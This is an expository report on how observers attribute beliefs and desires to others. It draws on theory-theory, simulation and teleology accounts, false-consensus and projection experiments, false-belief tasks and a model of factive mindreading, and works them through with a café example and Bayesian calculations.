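# Attributing beliefs and desires to an agent from what it does and says

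## What it means to attribute a belief or a desire

Attributing a belief to someone means holding that they take the world to be a certain way, and attributing a desire means holding that they want it to be a certain way. People do both all day, mostly without noticing. For example, a driver sees a pedestrian look up and step back onto the kerb, and concludes that she has seen the car. Psychologists call the ability to make these attributions mindreading or theory of mind, and philosophers often call it folk psychology. In this report, the agent is the person whose beliefs and desires are in question, and the observer is the person trying to work them out.

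An observer cannot see a belief directly and has to infer it from the agent's actions, words and circumstances, along with whatever the observer already assumes about people. The inference is useful, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) shows. Steve wants a banana, and believes that there are none left at home but some at the grocery store. An observer who knows this can explain why Steve has just gone out, predict where he is heading, and meet him there.

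### Belief, desire and practical inference

Beliefs and desires differ in what should change when they don't match the world. Suppose Mara believes that the north café is open, but it is shut. Her belief is wrong, and she ought to change it. If she wants a coffee and has none, there is nothing wrong with her desire. If anything needs to change, it is the world, and she can change it by getting a coffee. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. "Belief" and "desire" also cover more here than they do in conversation. Mara believes that the café has a floor, though she has never thought about it, and a mild preference for sitting by the window counts as a desire.

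A practical inference is reasoning from what one wants and what one believes to what to do. Mara's goes like this:

- She wants coffee.
- She believes that the north café is open.
- So she walks to the north café.

Neither premise alone would be enough to make her go. She could want coffee without knowing where to get it, and an open café gives her no reason to go unless she wants something there. The inference also depends on assumptions that people rarely state: that the café sells coffee, that she can pay, that she isn't about to miss a train, and that her knee is well enough for her to walk that far.

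An observer sees Mara walking north and wants to know what she believes and desires. If the observer assumes that she wants coffee, the walk suggests that she believes the café is open. But if the observer knows that she read the "closed today" notice on its door an hour ago, the walk suggests that she wants something else, perhaps to meet a friend on the café steps. In each case, the observer has to assume either the belief or the desire to infer the other, so reverse practical inference (working back from an action to the attitudes that would have made it reasonable) can't start from the action alone. Usually the observer fills in the belief first, by assuming that Mara believes what the observer does.

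Since the conclusion is rarely certain, it helps to state it as a probability. The prior probability of a hypothesis is how likely the observer takes it to be before some piece of evidence arrives, and the posterior probability is how likely the observer should take it to be afterwards. What moves one to the other is how much more often the evidence turns up when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Say an observer thinks it fifty-fifty that the café is open, and then sees a light in its window. The light is on 90% of the time when the café is open, and 30% of the time when it is shut, because of the cleaners. Out of 100 such mornings, 45 are open with the light on and 15 are shut with the light on, so the posterior probability that the café is open is 45 out of 60, or 75%. In general, for a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$:

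$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)+P(E\mid \text{not-}H)\,P(\text{not-}H)}$$

Evidence does not change the prior if it is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false. If Mara walks north every morning to get to work, we cannot infer anything about coffee from her walking north.

### How observers do it

Researchers have long disagreed about how people actually infer a belief from a walk. According to theory-theory, observers have a set of mostly tacit generalisations about how seeing, believing, wanting and acting are related, and they apply these to Mara much as they would apply rough physics to a falling plate. One generalisation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the law of the practical syllogism, is that someone who wants an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide on that action.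 Some theory-theorists think that children build up these generalisations from evidence, as scientists do, while others think that much of the theory is innate.

Simulation theorists reply that observers don't need a law about decisions because they can use their own ability to make them. The observer imagines wanting coffee and believing the café is open, decides what to do without acting on it, and attributes that decision to Mara. Stich and Nichols compared the two approaches to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. Using a law is like calculating the answer from aerodynamics, while simulation is like building a model and testing it, with the observer as the model.

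The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is theory in disguise. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and asks what he will do when the wind blows, the answer depends on what he knows about bridges, and he saw no reason why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman, defending simulation, answered that the same process can run in two people because people are much alike, whereas a person is nothing like a bridge. That seems right, but it makes the method's reliability depend on how similar the two people are.

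The third account is teleology, which Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018) defend against the other two in *The practical other*. On their view, the observer mostly considers Mara's situation rather than her mind. A coffee would do her good and the north café has coffee, so she has good reason to go there, and people tend to do what they have good reason to do. These reasons are facts about the world, so if the café is shut, Mara only thought she had a good reason to go. The observer then has to bring in her belief, and Perner and colleagues think observers do this by reasoning counterfactually that if the café were open, there would be good reason to walk there. They object that theory-theory turns the practical syllogism into a regularity in behaviour and leaves out the question of whether the action makes sense.

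### The errors each account predicts

The accounts are hard to tell apart in everyday cases, because all of them predict that Mara will walk to the café. They make different predictions about mistakes. Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, starts with a physics problem about where an inner tube lands after it shoots off the end of a spiral waterslide. Many people mistakenly draw a path that keeps curving through the air. Someone who tested the question with a scale model might misplace the landing point a little, but about equally to either side. We would expect a false theory to produce errors that always go the same way.

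Saxe finds errors of that kind in how people attribute mental states. In an experiment by Ruffman, a child and an adult watched someone move a bead, under cover, from a dish of red and green beads into a bag. A second dish held only yellow beads. The child knew that the bead was green, but the adult didn't. When asked what colour the adult thought it was, four-year-olds overwhelmingly answered red. A child who simulated the adult well should have said that the adult didn't know, and one who simulated badly, by failing to set aside what she knew, should have said green. Red fits neither case, but it does fit a child who follows a false rule that someone who doesn't know a thing must get it wrong.

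Adults also make errors about what others think. Kruger and Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how often they were responsible for good and bad events in the marriage, and how their spouse would answer. People took credit and blame about equally, but expected their spouse to claim more of the good than of the bad. Yet Saxe also argues that people generally expect others to be more rational than they are. If people predict others by simulating them, wrong inputs to the simulation don't obviously explain both errors, each in its own circumstances.

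Simulation theory is best at predicting egocentric errors. Setting aside one's own beliefs and preferences takes effort, so observers will often attribute to the agent what they themselves would think or want in its place. Saxe grants that the theory easily fits the curse of knowledge, the tendency to overestimate how much of one's own knowledge others share.

Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, try to show that simulation theory can account for the remaining cases. Their main example is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which 26 of 40 participants followed instructions all the way to what they believed was the strongest electric shock. Fourteen Yale students who had read a detailed description predicted that between 0 and 3% would. Short and Riggs argue that the students were calm and had no experimenter standing over them, so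 their simulation left out the pressure that made the participants obey. People who watched the sessions from hiding and knew all the details were also astonished, which suggests that the students' error didn't come from missing information.

This answer works well for Milgram because it predicts the direction of the error. It is less helpful for another study that Short and Riggs discuss, in which people still believed they were good or bad at a task after learning that the test behind the belief was bogus. Students who tried to predict this result were wrong more often than right. We could say that their simulation left out the bias, but that comes close to redescribing the mistake unless we can also say in advance which biases observers leave out. For the beads, Short and Riggs appeal instead to young children's limited processing capacity.

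Teleology predicts that when an agent has a false belief, or values something the observer doesn't, the observer will wrongly expect it to do what the facts give it reason to do. It also predicts that children should start to understand both kinds of case at about the same age, whereas on the standard theory-theory view they understand desires well before beliefs. Perner and colleagues tested this second prediction with a game in which children raced to fill a stack with beads and could poach beads from one another. Poaching makes sense only to a child who sees that what is good for one player is bad for another. Children who passed a standard test of understanding false beliefs poached two and a half times as often as those who failed it.

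A story about sweets makes a sharper test. A mother puts sweets on the top shelf, which her tall son can reach and her small daughter can't. The son comes in stooping and takes the sweets to his room, and the mother mistakes him for the daughter. She should think the sweets are still on the shelf, since the girl couldn't have reached them. But when children were asked where the mother thinks the sweets are, they tended to answer "the girl's room". They gave the same wrong answer when asked where the sweets would be if the girl had come instead. Simulating the mother should have led them to the top shelf without much trouble. The result is striking, but it comes from a conference poster that Perner co-wrote.

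Most people working on the question now expect some mixture of simulation and theory. Heal's version divides the work between them sensibly. If someone wants sushi and knows a place that delivers, an observer can predict what they will order by thinking the problem through, but the observer needs to know something about a drug to predict what it will do to them.

### When an attribution is right

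None of this settles what makes an attribution correct. For a realist, the observer is right about Mara if she has an internal state that is the belief that the café is open, and that state helps cause her walk. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a view of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) calls such commitments "heavy-duty".

Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, found no good evidence that people assume in everyday talk that beliefs are inner causes of behavior. When he says that his niece believes her mother loves her unconditionally, he is fitting her confession of some misdeed into a pattern of telling her mother everything and feeling safe with her. She wouldn't have confessed without the belief, but it doesn't follow that the belief is part of a mechanism that produced the confession. Curry takes this picture from Gilbert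 Ryle, who described beliefs in 1949 as dispositions to act, think and feel. His argument leaves open whether cognitive science will find inner states that match our beliefs.

Dennett based his view on a method of prediction he called the intentional stance. The observer decides to treat a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will do what would serve those desires if those beliefs were true. The forum essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* compares this with Dennett's design stance, in which the observer ignores what a thing is made of and predicts that it will do what its designer built it to do, as people do with their computers.

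A realist about beliefs can consistently use the intentional stance. Stich (2011) explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* that whether the stance works for an object is a practical question, which we can settle without asking whether the object "really" has beliefs, and that it plainly works for some computers. Interpretationism is the further claim that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts or explains its behaviour well enough. Dennett also accepted this claim, and thought beliefs were about as real as centres of gravity, which are not parts one could find inside an object.

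The disagreement matters when two attributions predict equally well. Two different sets of beliefs and desires might both fit everything Mara has done and everything she would ever do. The realist thinks one of them may still be false, while the interpretationist thinks there is no further fact that could make it false.

Real observers never see enough of an agent's behavior to settle exactly what it believes. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, point out that a boy who looks for his chocolate in the blue cupboard may believe that it is there every day except Thursdays, and a handful of observations can't rule this out. People are also inconsistent, so the observer has to decide which of an agent's choices to treat as slips. Apperly and colleagues conclude that accuracy can't be the only standard, and that good mindreaders make attributions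 that other people, including the agent, would find plausible and appropriate. In a study they describe, adults judged a picture of a man with his daughter. Given no background, 20% said that he was worried about news he had to give her. Among adults who read that he had invited her out to tell her he was divorcing her mother, 80% said so. Agreement alone is a weak check, however, because people who share a false assumption will agree on the same mistake.

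Realists and interpretationists can accept the same tests of an attribution. The most important is success on new behaviour. An attribution made to fit one walk should also predict other things Mara does. If she believes that the north café is open, she will send a friend there when the friend asks for coffee, and she will probably turn round if someone tells her it is shut. Interpretationists hold that this predictive success is what makes the attribution right, while realists take it as evidence of a state that causes the behaviour. The observer should also compare the attribution with its rivals, because "she wants coffee" gains no support from a walk that "she is going to work" predicts just as well. The observer can also look for evidence beyond the walk, such as a search for the café's opening hours on Mara's phone ten minutes before she left.

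## Starting from the assumption that others believe what you believe

To predict where Mara will walk, an observer has to attribute some beliefs to her, and the easiest ones to start from are the observer's own. An observer who knows that the north café is open presumes that Mara knows it too. In default belief attribution, the observer assumes that the agent shares the observer's beliefs unless there is reason to think otherwise.

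### The true-belief default

Wang and Leslie (2016), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the ‘Real Deal’?*, call this assumption the true-belief default. They illustrate it with a visitor to an unfamiliar town who asks a passerby the way to the museum. Asking makes sense only if the visitor assumes that the passerby is right about where the museum is. Wang and Leslie claim that people make the same assumption when they already know the way and are only trying to work out what the passerby thinks. Because they take their own belief about the museum's location to be true, they attribute that belief to the passerby.

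Alan Leslie and his colleagues describe this as a two-step process. One mechanism proposes beliefs the agent might have, usually including the observer's own and sometimes another based on what the agent has seen. A selection process then picks the observer's own belief, unless it is strong enough to suppress that choice. Psychologists have mostly studied the model with false-belief tasks, in which a child predicts where someone will look for an object that another person moved while that someone was away.

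A child who gives the wrong answer in a false-belief task might just be reporting where the object is, without attributing a belief to anyone. Kikuno, Mitchell and Ziegler compared response times to distinguish these possibilities. Preschoolers took longer to answer a question about someone's true belief than a question about reality, even though the answers were the same. This suggests that the children were working out what the person believed, and that they did so by assuming the person shared their own belief.

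Wang and Leslie call the default a "rational prior" because people's beliefs about everyday matters are usually true. This reason is weaker for questions that people often get wrong. If the observer and the agent are each right 95% of the time about yes-or-no questions of some kind, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens $0.95^2+0.05^2$, or about 90%, of the time. If each is right only 60% of the time, they agree 52% of the time, which is barely better than chance. So the default should work well for the location of a café and badly for next year's house prices. But people often share their sources, which makes their mistakes related. Two walkers with the same out-of-date map will agree more often than this calculation predicts, and each will be right about what the other believes even where the map is wrong about the road.

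### Starting with no adjustment

Robert Gordon, one of the philosophers who introduced simulation theory, extends the default to desires and to everything else that goes into planning an action. In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, he proposes that observers explaining someone else's behaviour start with all their own beliefs and desires and change only what they need to. He compares this with video compression, which treats each frame as a prediction of the next one and stores only the differences. When a pedestrian steps around a puddle, for example, observers can use their own knowledge that the puddle is there and that few people like wet feet. They would lose that knowledge if they suspended all their own attitudes, but they have to be able to change some of them to understand anyone who differs from them.

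Often you can attribute your own beliefs to another person without adjusting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tornado approaching two people who have both heard the siren. Neither has to imagine being in the other's place, because they are already in the same situation.

Gordon also suspects that his belief that people tend to avoid puddles comes from projecting his own desire to avoid them, not from watching people near puddles. If he is right, some of the general knowledge that theory-theorists attribute to observers comes from earlier projection.

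However, Wang and Leslie's reason for the default doesn't apply to desires. Two people who look at a puddle will both believe it is there because it *is* there, but no similar fact makes them both mind getting wet. An observer who projects a desire has to assume that people are alike, which is much less certain than that they live in the same world.

### Charity and humanity

Leslie and Gordon describe how observers attribute beliefs. Philosophers have also asked how observers ought to do this, and two of their answers look like idealised versions of the default assumption that others believe what we believe.

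Under Donald Davidson's principle of charity, an observer should attribute beliefs that are mostly true by the observer's own standards. Davidson developed the principle for interpreting a speaker whose language the observer doesn't know, but it applies to belief in general. He thought the observer had no choice but to be charitable. Mara can be wrong about the café only if she has beliefs about it, and it is hard to see how she could have those without being right about a great deal else, such as that it is a building and that people drink coffee in it. An observer who finds nearly all of someone's beliefs false has probably misidentified those beliefs.

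Richard Grandy named the principle of humanity in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). Under this principle, an observer should attribute beliefs and desires that are connected to one another and to the world in a familiar human way. In practice, the observer asks what they would believe and want in the agent's circumstances.

Suppose the north café is open, but the owner has forgotten to take down yesterday's "closed today" notice. Mara walks up to the door, reads the notice, and goes on to another café. The observer knows the north café is open. If the observer simply attributed as many true beliefs to Mara as possible, they would conclude that she believes this too, and would have to find another reason for her walking on, perhaps that she prefers the cakes elsewhere. An observer following the principle of humanity would conclude that she believes the north café is shut, because anyone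 who had read the notice would.

Humanity clearly gives the better answer here, because simple charity keeps Mara's beliefs true only by inventing a desire for which there is no evidence. Davidson himself asked observers to find agents right only where that was plausible, and he allowed for mistakes that one can explain, so a careful follower of his would probably agree with Grandy about Mara. But humanity has a weakness too, because the observer has to judge what a person would think in front of that door and can directly consult only their own thoughts.

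### Do people project too much?

The best-known evidence that people rely too heavily on themselves as a guide to others comes from Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*. They gave each of 320 Stanford students one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a man outside a supermarket asks what you think of the shop, you praise it, and he then asks you to sign a release so that the film of your answer can be used in a commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would make each choice, then said what they would do themselves.

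To check that the result didn't depend on the choices being hypothetical, Ross and colleagues asked another 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half of them and "Repent" for the other half. The students could refuse and still get their course credit. Once they had decided, they estimated how many others would agree to wear it.

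| Choice | Share who made it | Estimate by those who made it | Estimate by those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the supermarket release | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Vote for individual term papers | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% |
| Pay a speeding fine by mail | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% |
| Vote for a space cutback | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% |
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" (real request) | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| Wear "Repent" (real request) | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% |

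In every row, people who made a choice thought it more common than people who didn't. Ross and colleagues called this a false consensus, and projection is the more general name for estimating other people's opinions or preferences from one's own. The name "false consensus" can mislead because the effect is relative. Students who agreed to wear "Eat at Joe's" underestimated how many others would agree. Their estimate was off by 9 points, while that of the students who refused was off by 27.

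Ross and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked 80 students about themselves and about college students in general. On 32 of 34 usable questions, the students' estimates were skewed towards their own answers. Students who expected a woman on the Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63% of students expected this too, while those who didn't expect it estimated 35%. The skew was negligible for everyday activities such as playing tennis or watching television. Students probably know more about how often their friends play tennis than about what their friends expect of the Supreme Court, although the study didn't test this.

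People might also inflate their estimates to make their own choices look normal. If so, the effect should be larger when they choose before they estimate, because they already have a choice to justify. FORRT's *False Consensus Effect*, an open textbook chapter, notes that a 1985 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues found no statistical evidence of such a difference.

### Why one's own view is evidence

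Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that much of this projection may be reasonable. A student who has no idea how many others would wear the board still knows what one student would do, and it shouldn't matter that this student is the one making the estimate. If a choice is common, any given person is more likely to make it, and because correlation is symmetric, one person's making it is evidence that it is common. Dawes (1999) later complained that even some professional researchers miss this point.

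Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, work through the argument with an urn of 100 chips, each blue or red. The 101 possible mixtures, from no blue chips to 100, are equally likely, so the expected share of blue is 1/2. Drawing a blue chip rules out the urn with no blue chips and makes the bluer urns more probable. For example, the probability of the urn with 80 blue chips rises from 0.0099 to 0.0158. Averaging over all the urns with their new probabilities gives an expected blue share of about 0.67.

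The same calculation works for opinions. Let $p$ be the share of a large population who agree with some statement, and suppose that the observer starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The expected share is then 1/2. If the share is $p$, the probability that the observer, as one member of the population, agrees is also $p$. So on finding that they agree, observers should weight each possible value by $p$:

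$$E[p\mid \text{I agree}]=\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p\,dp}{\int_0^1 p\,dp}=\frac{1/3}{1/2}=\frac{2}{3}$$

An observer who disagrees gets 1/3 by the same reasoning. Two people could therefore reason correctly and still end up 33 points apart, even though at least one of them must be wrong about the population. Only one gap in the table is larger than this, the 40-point gap for "Repent".

The uniform prior assumes that the students knew nothing about one another, so this argument doesn't fully show that their projection was justified. Under this prior, with $n$ known answers, of which $k$ are "agree", the expected share is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. If a student has already seen eight other people choose, the student's own choice is the ninth answer, and changing it from "disagree" to "agree" moves the estimate by only 1/11, or about 9 points. Most of the gaps that Ross and colleagues found are around twice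 that. Whether their students projected too much depends on how much they already knew about their peers, which nobody measured.

### Testing whether people overweight their own case

Krueger and Clement got around this by giving people other evidence and seeing whether they used it. In one experiment, 97 students said whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and estimated what percentage of people would. A computer then showed them the answer of someone supposedly picked at random from earlier participants, and they estimated the percentage again.

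Students whose answer differed from the other person's had one "agree" and one "disagree" to go on, so it shouldn't have mattered which answer was their own. But those who had agreed with the statement estimated 59% on average, and those who had disagreed estimated 47%. Across all the students, their own answer moved the final estimate by 21 points, and the other person's answer moved it by fewer than 10. The students expected the other person to project too. They thought someone who agreed with the statement would give an estimate about 17 points higher than someone who didn't, but this didn't lead them to correct their own estimates.

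In another experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated what percentage of people had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then twenty. By Dawes's rule, imagining twenty who had all agreed should raise everyone's estimate above 90%, and a student's own choice should change it by about 4 points. Students who would have worn the board themselves estimated 67% at the end, and those who wouldn't have estimated 52%. The gap between the two groups had only fallen from 20 points to 15.

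The students may not have believed that twenty strangers were all happy to wear a sandwich board. People who distrust a sample should give it less weight, which leaves more for their own case. But a comparison group estimated the share of blue chips in an urn, where there was nobody to distrust, and after twenty blue chips in a row their estimate had reached only 84%. So some of the sluggishness is a general failure to learn enough from samples. I think distrust explains the experiment about criticism less convincingly, because it isn't surprising that one stranger disagrees.

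The chip results also cast doubt on the idea that projection is intuitive statistics. After one blue chip, three-quarters of the group still said 50%. People apparently learn almost nothing from a single chip but a great deal from a single opinion if it is their own. Projection can bring them close to the right answer when they have no other information, but probably not because they have reasoned as Dawes did.

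Ignoring one's own beliefs would not make these estimates more accurate. In a third experiment, Krueger and Clement asked students to estimate how many adults would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality questionnaire. The estimates were barely related to the true percentages, with an average correlation of 0.07, which fell to 0.01 when the influence of the students' own answers was statistically removed. The little the students knew about which statements were more widely accepted came from projecting, which helps because most people are in the majority most of the time.

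### Whom to project onto

An observer's own belief or preference is a sample of one from the groups the observer belongs to. It is weaker evidence about people outside those groups, and for them the observer might do better to start from what people in the agent's group tend to think. For example, a student may want to guess whether a new colleague will enjoy a loud party. If he is also a student, she might ask whether she would enjoy it, but if he is seventy, she might ask what seventy-year-olds like. The second strategy is stereotyping, in the neutral sense of inferring a person's attitudes from those one associates with the person's group.

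Daniel Ames proposed in 2004 that people switch between projection and stereotyping depending on how similar they feel to the person they are judging. In three studies, he varied how similar participants felt to that person, and those who felt more similar projected more and stereotyped less. This result may not be reliable. Ishii and Takezawa tried to replicate it in *Strategies for the inference of mental states*, and all four studies they report went against the hypothesis. An earlier study by Krueger and Zeiger supports part of the idea. Their participants projected too much when they judged people in general or their own gender, but not when they judged an out-group. This leaves open whether people turn to stereotypes when they stop projecting.

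I think the proposal is half right as advice. An observer should project less onto people who are different, but only when the difference matters to the question. The colleague's age may help predict whether he likes loud music, but it is almost no help in predicting whether he knows that the café is open. Whether he has walked past it this morning matters far more for that.

Stereotypes also tend to come from whatever is easiest to see. In *Mind Misreading*, Spaulding points out that observers notice age, race and gender most readily and quickly infer character traits from them. Observers can set these inferences aside with time and effort, but this is much harder when they are tired or distracted. A stereotype is only as good as the evidence about how common an attitude is in the group, and a quick impression of someone's face doesn't provide that evidence.

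### When the default has failed

The clearest sign that an attribution is wrong is that the agent does something unexpected. The observer expected Mara to go into the north café, but she walked past it. Often, though, nothing tests the attribution. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) gives the example of assuming that your spouse shares all your views on bringing up children, a mistake that may come to light only once you have children.

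The observer's explanations of the agent's behaviour can also reveal this assumption. Ross and colleagues asked the students in the real sandwich-board study to rate the personalities of one person who had agreed to wear the board and one who had refused. Students who had refused drew much stronger conclusions about the person who agreed than about the person who refused (140 against 107 on a combined measure of eight traits). Students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. People seem to treat a choice like their own as a normal response to the situation, and a different choice as a sign of what someone is like. So an observer who starts to think that an agent must be strange or spineless has reason to check whether the agent saw the situation differently.

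People are especially likely to assume that others share their beliefs when the situation is open to interpretation. Ross and colleagues suggest that some students pictured their friends laughing at them and refused to wear the board, while others thought mainly about letting the experimenter down and agreed. Each group then assumed that everyone else was facing the same choice. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) supports this explanation by showing that the effect tends to be larger for questions that leave more room for interpretation. Whether most people would wear the board leaves more room for interpretation than whether the café is open.

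Observers can misread people even in settings that seem familiar. Google's headquarters looks like a university campus on the surface, and Spaulding, who knows how universities work, expects that she would misread people there if she treated it as one. Observers are most confident in settings that seem familiar, so they are least likely to check their assumptions there.

Trying to be less self-centred doesn't seem to help much either. In the experiment with 40 statements, Krueger and Clement warned some students about the bias and asked them to be as accurate as possible. These students' estimates leaned towards their own answers as much as before. Showing students the true percentage after each estimate reduced their average error from about 22 points to about 19, but didn't remove the lean. Krueger and Clement also cite a study by Goethals in which the bias disappeared when people saw a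 sample of answers that matched the population. Observers who want to know what people think should therefore ask some of them, and count their own opinion as one more answer.

With a single agent, the observer should look for the smallest change that explains what happened. When Mara walks past the open café, the observer could decide that she no longer likes coffee or that she is indecisive, but should check the door first. If yesterday's notice is still on it, Mara has one false belief about today's opening hours, and the observer has no reason to stop assuming that she knows where the road goes and what a café sells.

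## Correcting for what the agent could not know

When Mara read yesterday's notice on the café door, she formed a belief that the observer knew was false. The observer could have predicted this without waiting for her to walk past, by asking what she had seen, heard or read about the café that day. In attributing beliefs, the observer starts from their own, because the agent probably shares most of them. The second step is to remove the ones that the agent had no way of acquiring.

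### What the agent had access to

Suppose that a pipe bursts in the north café at noon and the owner has to close. The observer lives across the street and sees it happen. To work out what other people believe about the café, the observer should ask how they could have found out, when they last had the chance, and what has changed since. The answers may differ from person to person:

- Mara walks past at one o'clock and sees the water, so she knows that the café is shut.
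- Her brother checked the opening hours at eleven and has heard nothing since, so he believes that it is open.
- A tourist has never heard of the café and has no belief about it either way.
- Her neighbour also checked at eleven, then slept until four, by which time the owner had mopped up and reopened. He believes that the café is open and he is right, but only by luck.

The brother and the tourist both lack a fact that the observer has at one o'clock, but the brother will walk straight to a locked door, while the tourist could go anywhere. The observer should assume that the brother still believes what was true at eleven, and should not attribute any belief on the matter to the tourist. In Ruffman's bead experiment, four-year-olds treated ignorance as a false belief: they expected an adult who hadn't seen the bead to name the wrong colour.

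An agent's access to information is only a guide to what it believes. People can stand in front of a notice without reading it, so an observer who goes by what is visible will attribute too much knowledge to them. The same observer will attribute too little to Mara if a friend has texted her about the pipe without anyone in the street noticing.

### The false-belief task

Psychologists test this step with the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In a common version, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves. While she is out, Anne moves the ball to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks a child where she will look for it. Most children under about four say the box.

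To answer correctly, the child has to keep track of both where the ball is and where Sally thinks it is. The ball is in the box, but Sally thinks it is in the basket because she saw it go in and didn't see it being moved. She will look where she thinks it is, even though the child knows she is wrong. If Sally had stayed to watch, the child could have answered correctly by saying where the ball was, without thinking about Sally.

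According to Alan Leslie, a child has to inhibit the default to give the right answer. A three-year-old might therefore understand that people can be wrong, and even consider the basket, but still fail the task because the default is too strong to inhibit.

If attributing a false belief always requires this inhibition, adults should show signs of it, and they do take longer to report a false belief than a true one. But O'Connor, Lucas and Riggs (2023) point out in *Rethinking Egocentric Bias* that adults are often also slower to say where an object really is when someone else is wrong about its location. Adults don't have to inhibit their own belief to say where the object is, so the delay may just come from keeping two conflicting locations in mind.

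O'Connor and colleagues tracked computer mouse movements to look for interference from people's own knowledge. Adults watched videos in which a man moved some keys from one cup to another, either in front of a woman or while she was out of the room. They then moved the cursor from the bottom of the screen to "red" or "blue" in the top corners to say where the keys were or where the woman thought they were. If people had to overcome their own knowledge to report her false belief, the cursor should have swerved towards the wrong answer on the way.

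The first experiment, with 76 people, showed no sign of this bias. People made more mistakes on questions about belief, and more after videos in which the woman was wrong, but the combination caused no extra difficulty. Two more experiments tested whether the timing of the videos, or a habit of concentrating on the woman's belief, had hidden the bias, and they didn't find it either. This is good evidence that adults don't have to suppress their own belief every time they attribute a false one. It is weaker evidence about three-year-olds, because adults may have learned to do without a step that children still need.

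Researchers also disagree about how early children can represent false beliefs. Instead of asking children questions, some experimenters measure where infants look, or for how long, while someone searches for an object that has moved. Kovács and colleagues reported in 2010 that even seven-month-olds were sensitive to what another person believed. This is hard to reconcile with three-year-olds' wrong answers. Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* that people have several mindreading systems, which use different models of the mind. If so, a child could look in the right place but still answer the question incorrectly.

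However, some of the looking results may not be real. O'Connor and colleagues list several failed attempts, some of them with adults, to reproduce key findings about where people look in anticipation of a search. Adults understand false beliefs, so a method that can miss this ability in them is a poor way to settle whether infants have it.

### Tracking who knows what

An observer can correct for missing access by representing the content of the agent's belief, for example that Sally thinks the ball is in the basket. A less demanding method is factive attribution, in which the observer only tracks which facts the agent knows. The observer remembers where the ball is and that Sally knows this. When Anne moves the ball, the observer stops counting Sally as knowing where it is, but cannot represent her as thinking that it is in the basket.

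Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, built a mathematical model to work out when the less demanding method is better. In the model, an actor faces several closed boxes, and a valuable item goes into a randomly chosen box, $B$. The actor either sees this happen ($A=1$) or doesn't ($A=0$). Sometimes a swap that the actor never sees ($D=1$) then puts the item in a randomly chosen box, which can be the one it was already in. The item's final location is $S$. The actor then chooses a box, $Y$. Actors who saw the item go in choose $B$ about 90% of the time, and the others choose at random.

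The observer sees everything and has to predict the actor's choice, but can't process it all in detail. Instead, the observer compresses $A$, $D$ and $B$ into a summary, $Z$, and makes a prediction from the summary and the item's real location. Quillien and Taylor-Davies assume that the observer already knows that location for other reasons, such as wanting the item. The best way of summarising is the one that solves this problem:

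$$\max_{q(z\mid a,d,b)} I(Y;Z\mid S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(A,D,B;Z)\le C$$

Here $q$ is the rule for turning events into summaries, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The observer wants a summary that adds as much as possible to what the item's location already reveals about the actor's choice, but the summary can carry only a limited amount of information, $C$, about what happened. Quillien and Taylor-Davies had an algorithm search for the best rule at each capacity, without building in the concepts of knowledge and belief, and then looked at the rules it found.

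For observers with little capacity, the best rule often uses only two summaries, in effect "knows" and "doesn't know". The first is for actors who saw the item go in and missed no swap, and the observer expects them to go to the item. The second is for everyone else, and the observer thinks they could go anywhere.

The table shows how an idealised observer of this kind performs in each case. The settings are those of the main experiments: three boxes, a 20% chance that the actor sees the item go in, and a 5% chance of a swap. The shares follow from these settings. For example, the actor sees the item go in and then misses a swap in $0.2\times 0.05=1\%$ of rounds, and in a third of those the item lands back in its original box.

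| Case | Share of rounds | Where the actor tends to go | What the factive observer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: saw the item go in, no swap | 19% | The item's box | The item's box |
| Ignorance: didn't see the item go in | 80% | Any box | Any box |
| False belief: missed a swap to another box | 0.67% | The original box | Any box |
| Accidentally true belief: missed a swap back into the same box | 0.33% | The item's box | Any box |

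The factive observer has the wrong expectation in only 1% of rounds. To get these right as well, the observer needs a separate summary for each box the actor might have in mind. Quillien and Taylor-Davies found that observers with more capacity typically use these in addition to "knows" and "doesn't know". That makes five summaries with three boxes and seven with five boxes, which is a lot of extra work for such a rare case.

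Factive attribution does best when unseen swaps are rare, when actors are not too likely to see the item go into a box, and when there are many boxes. If unseen swaps are common, so are false beliefs, and tracking them is worth the effort. The method also requires the observer to already know where the item is. When Quillien and Taylor-Davies made observers use capacity to find this out, factive attribution no longer emerged.

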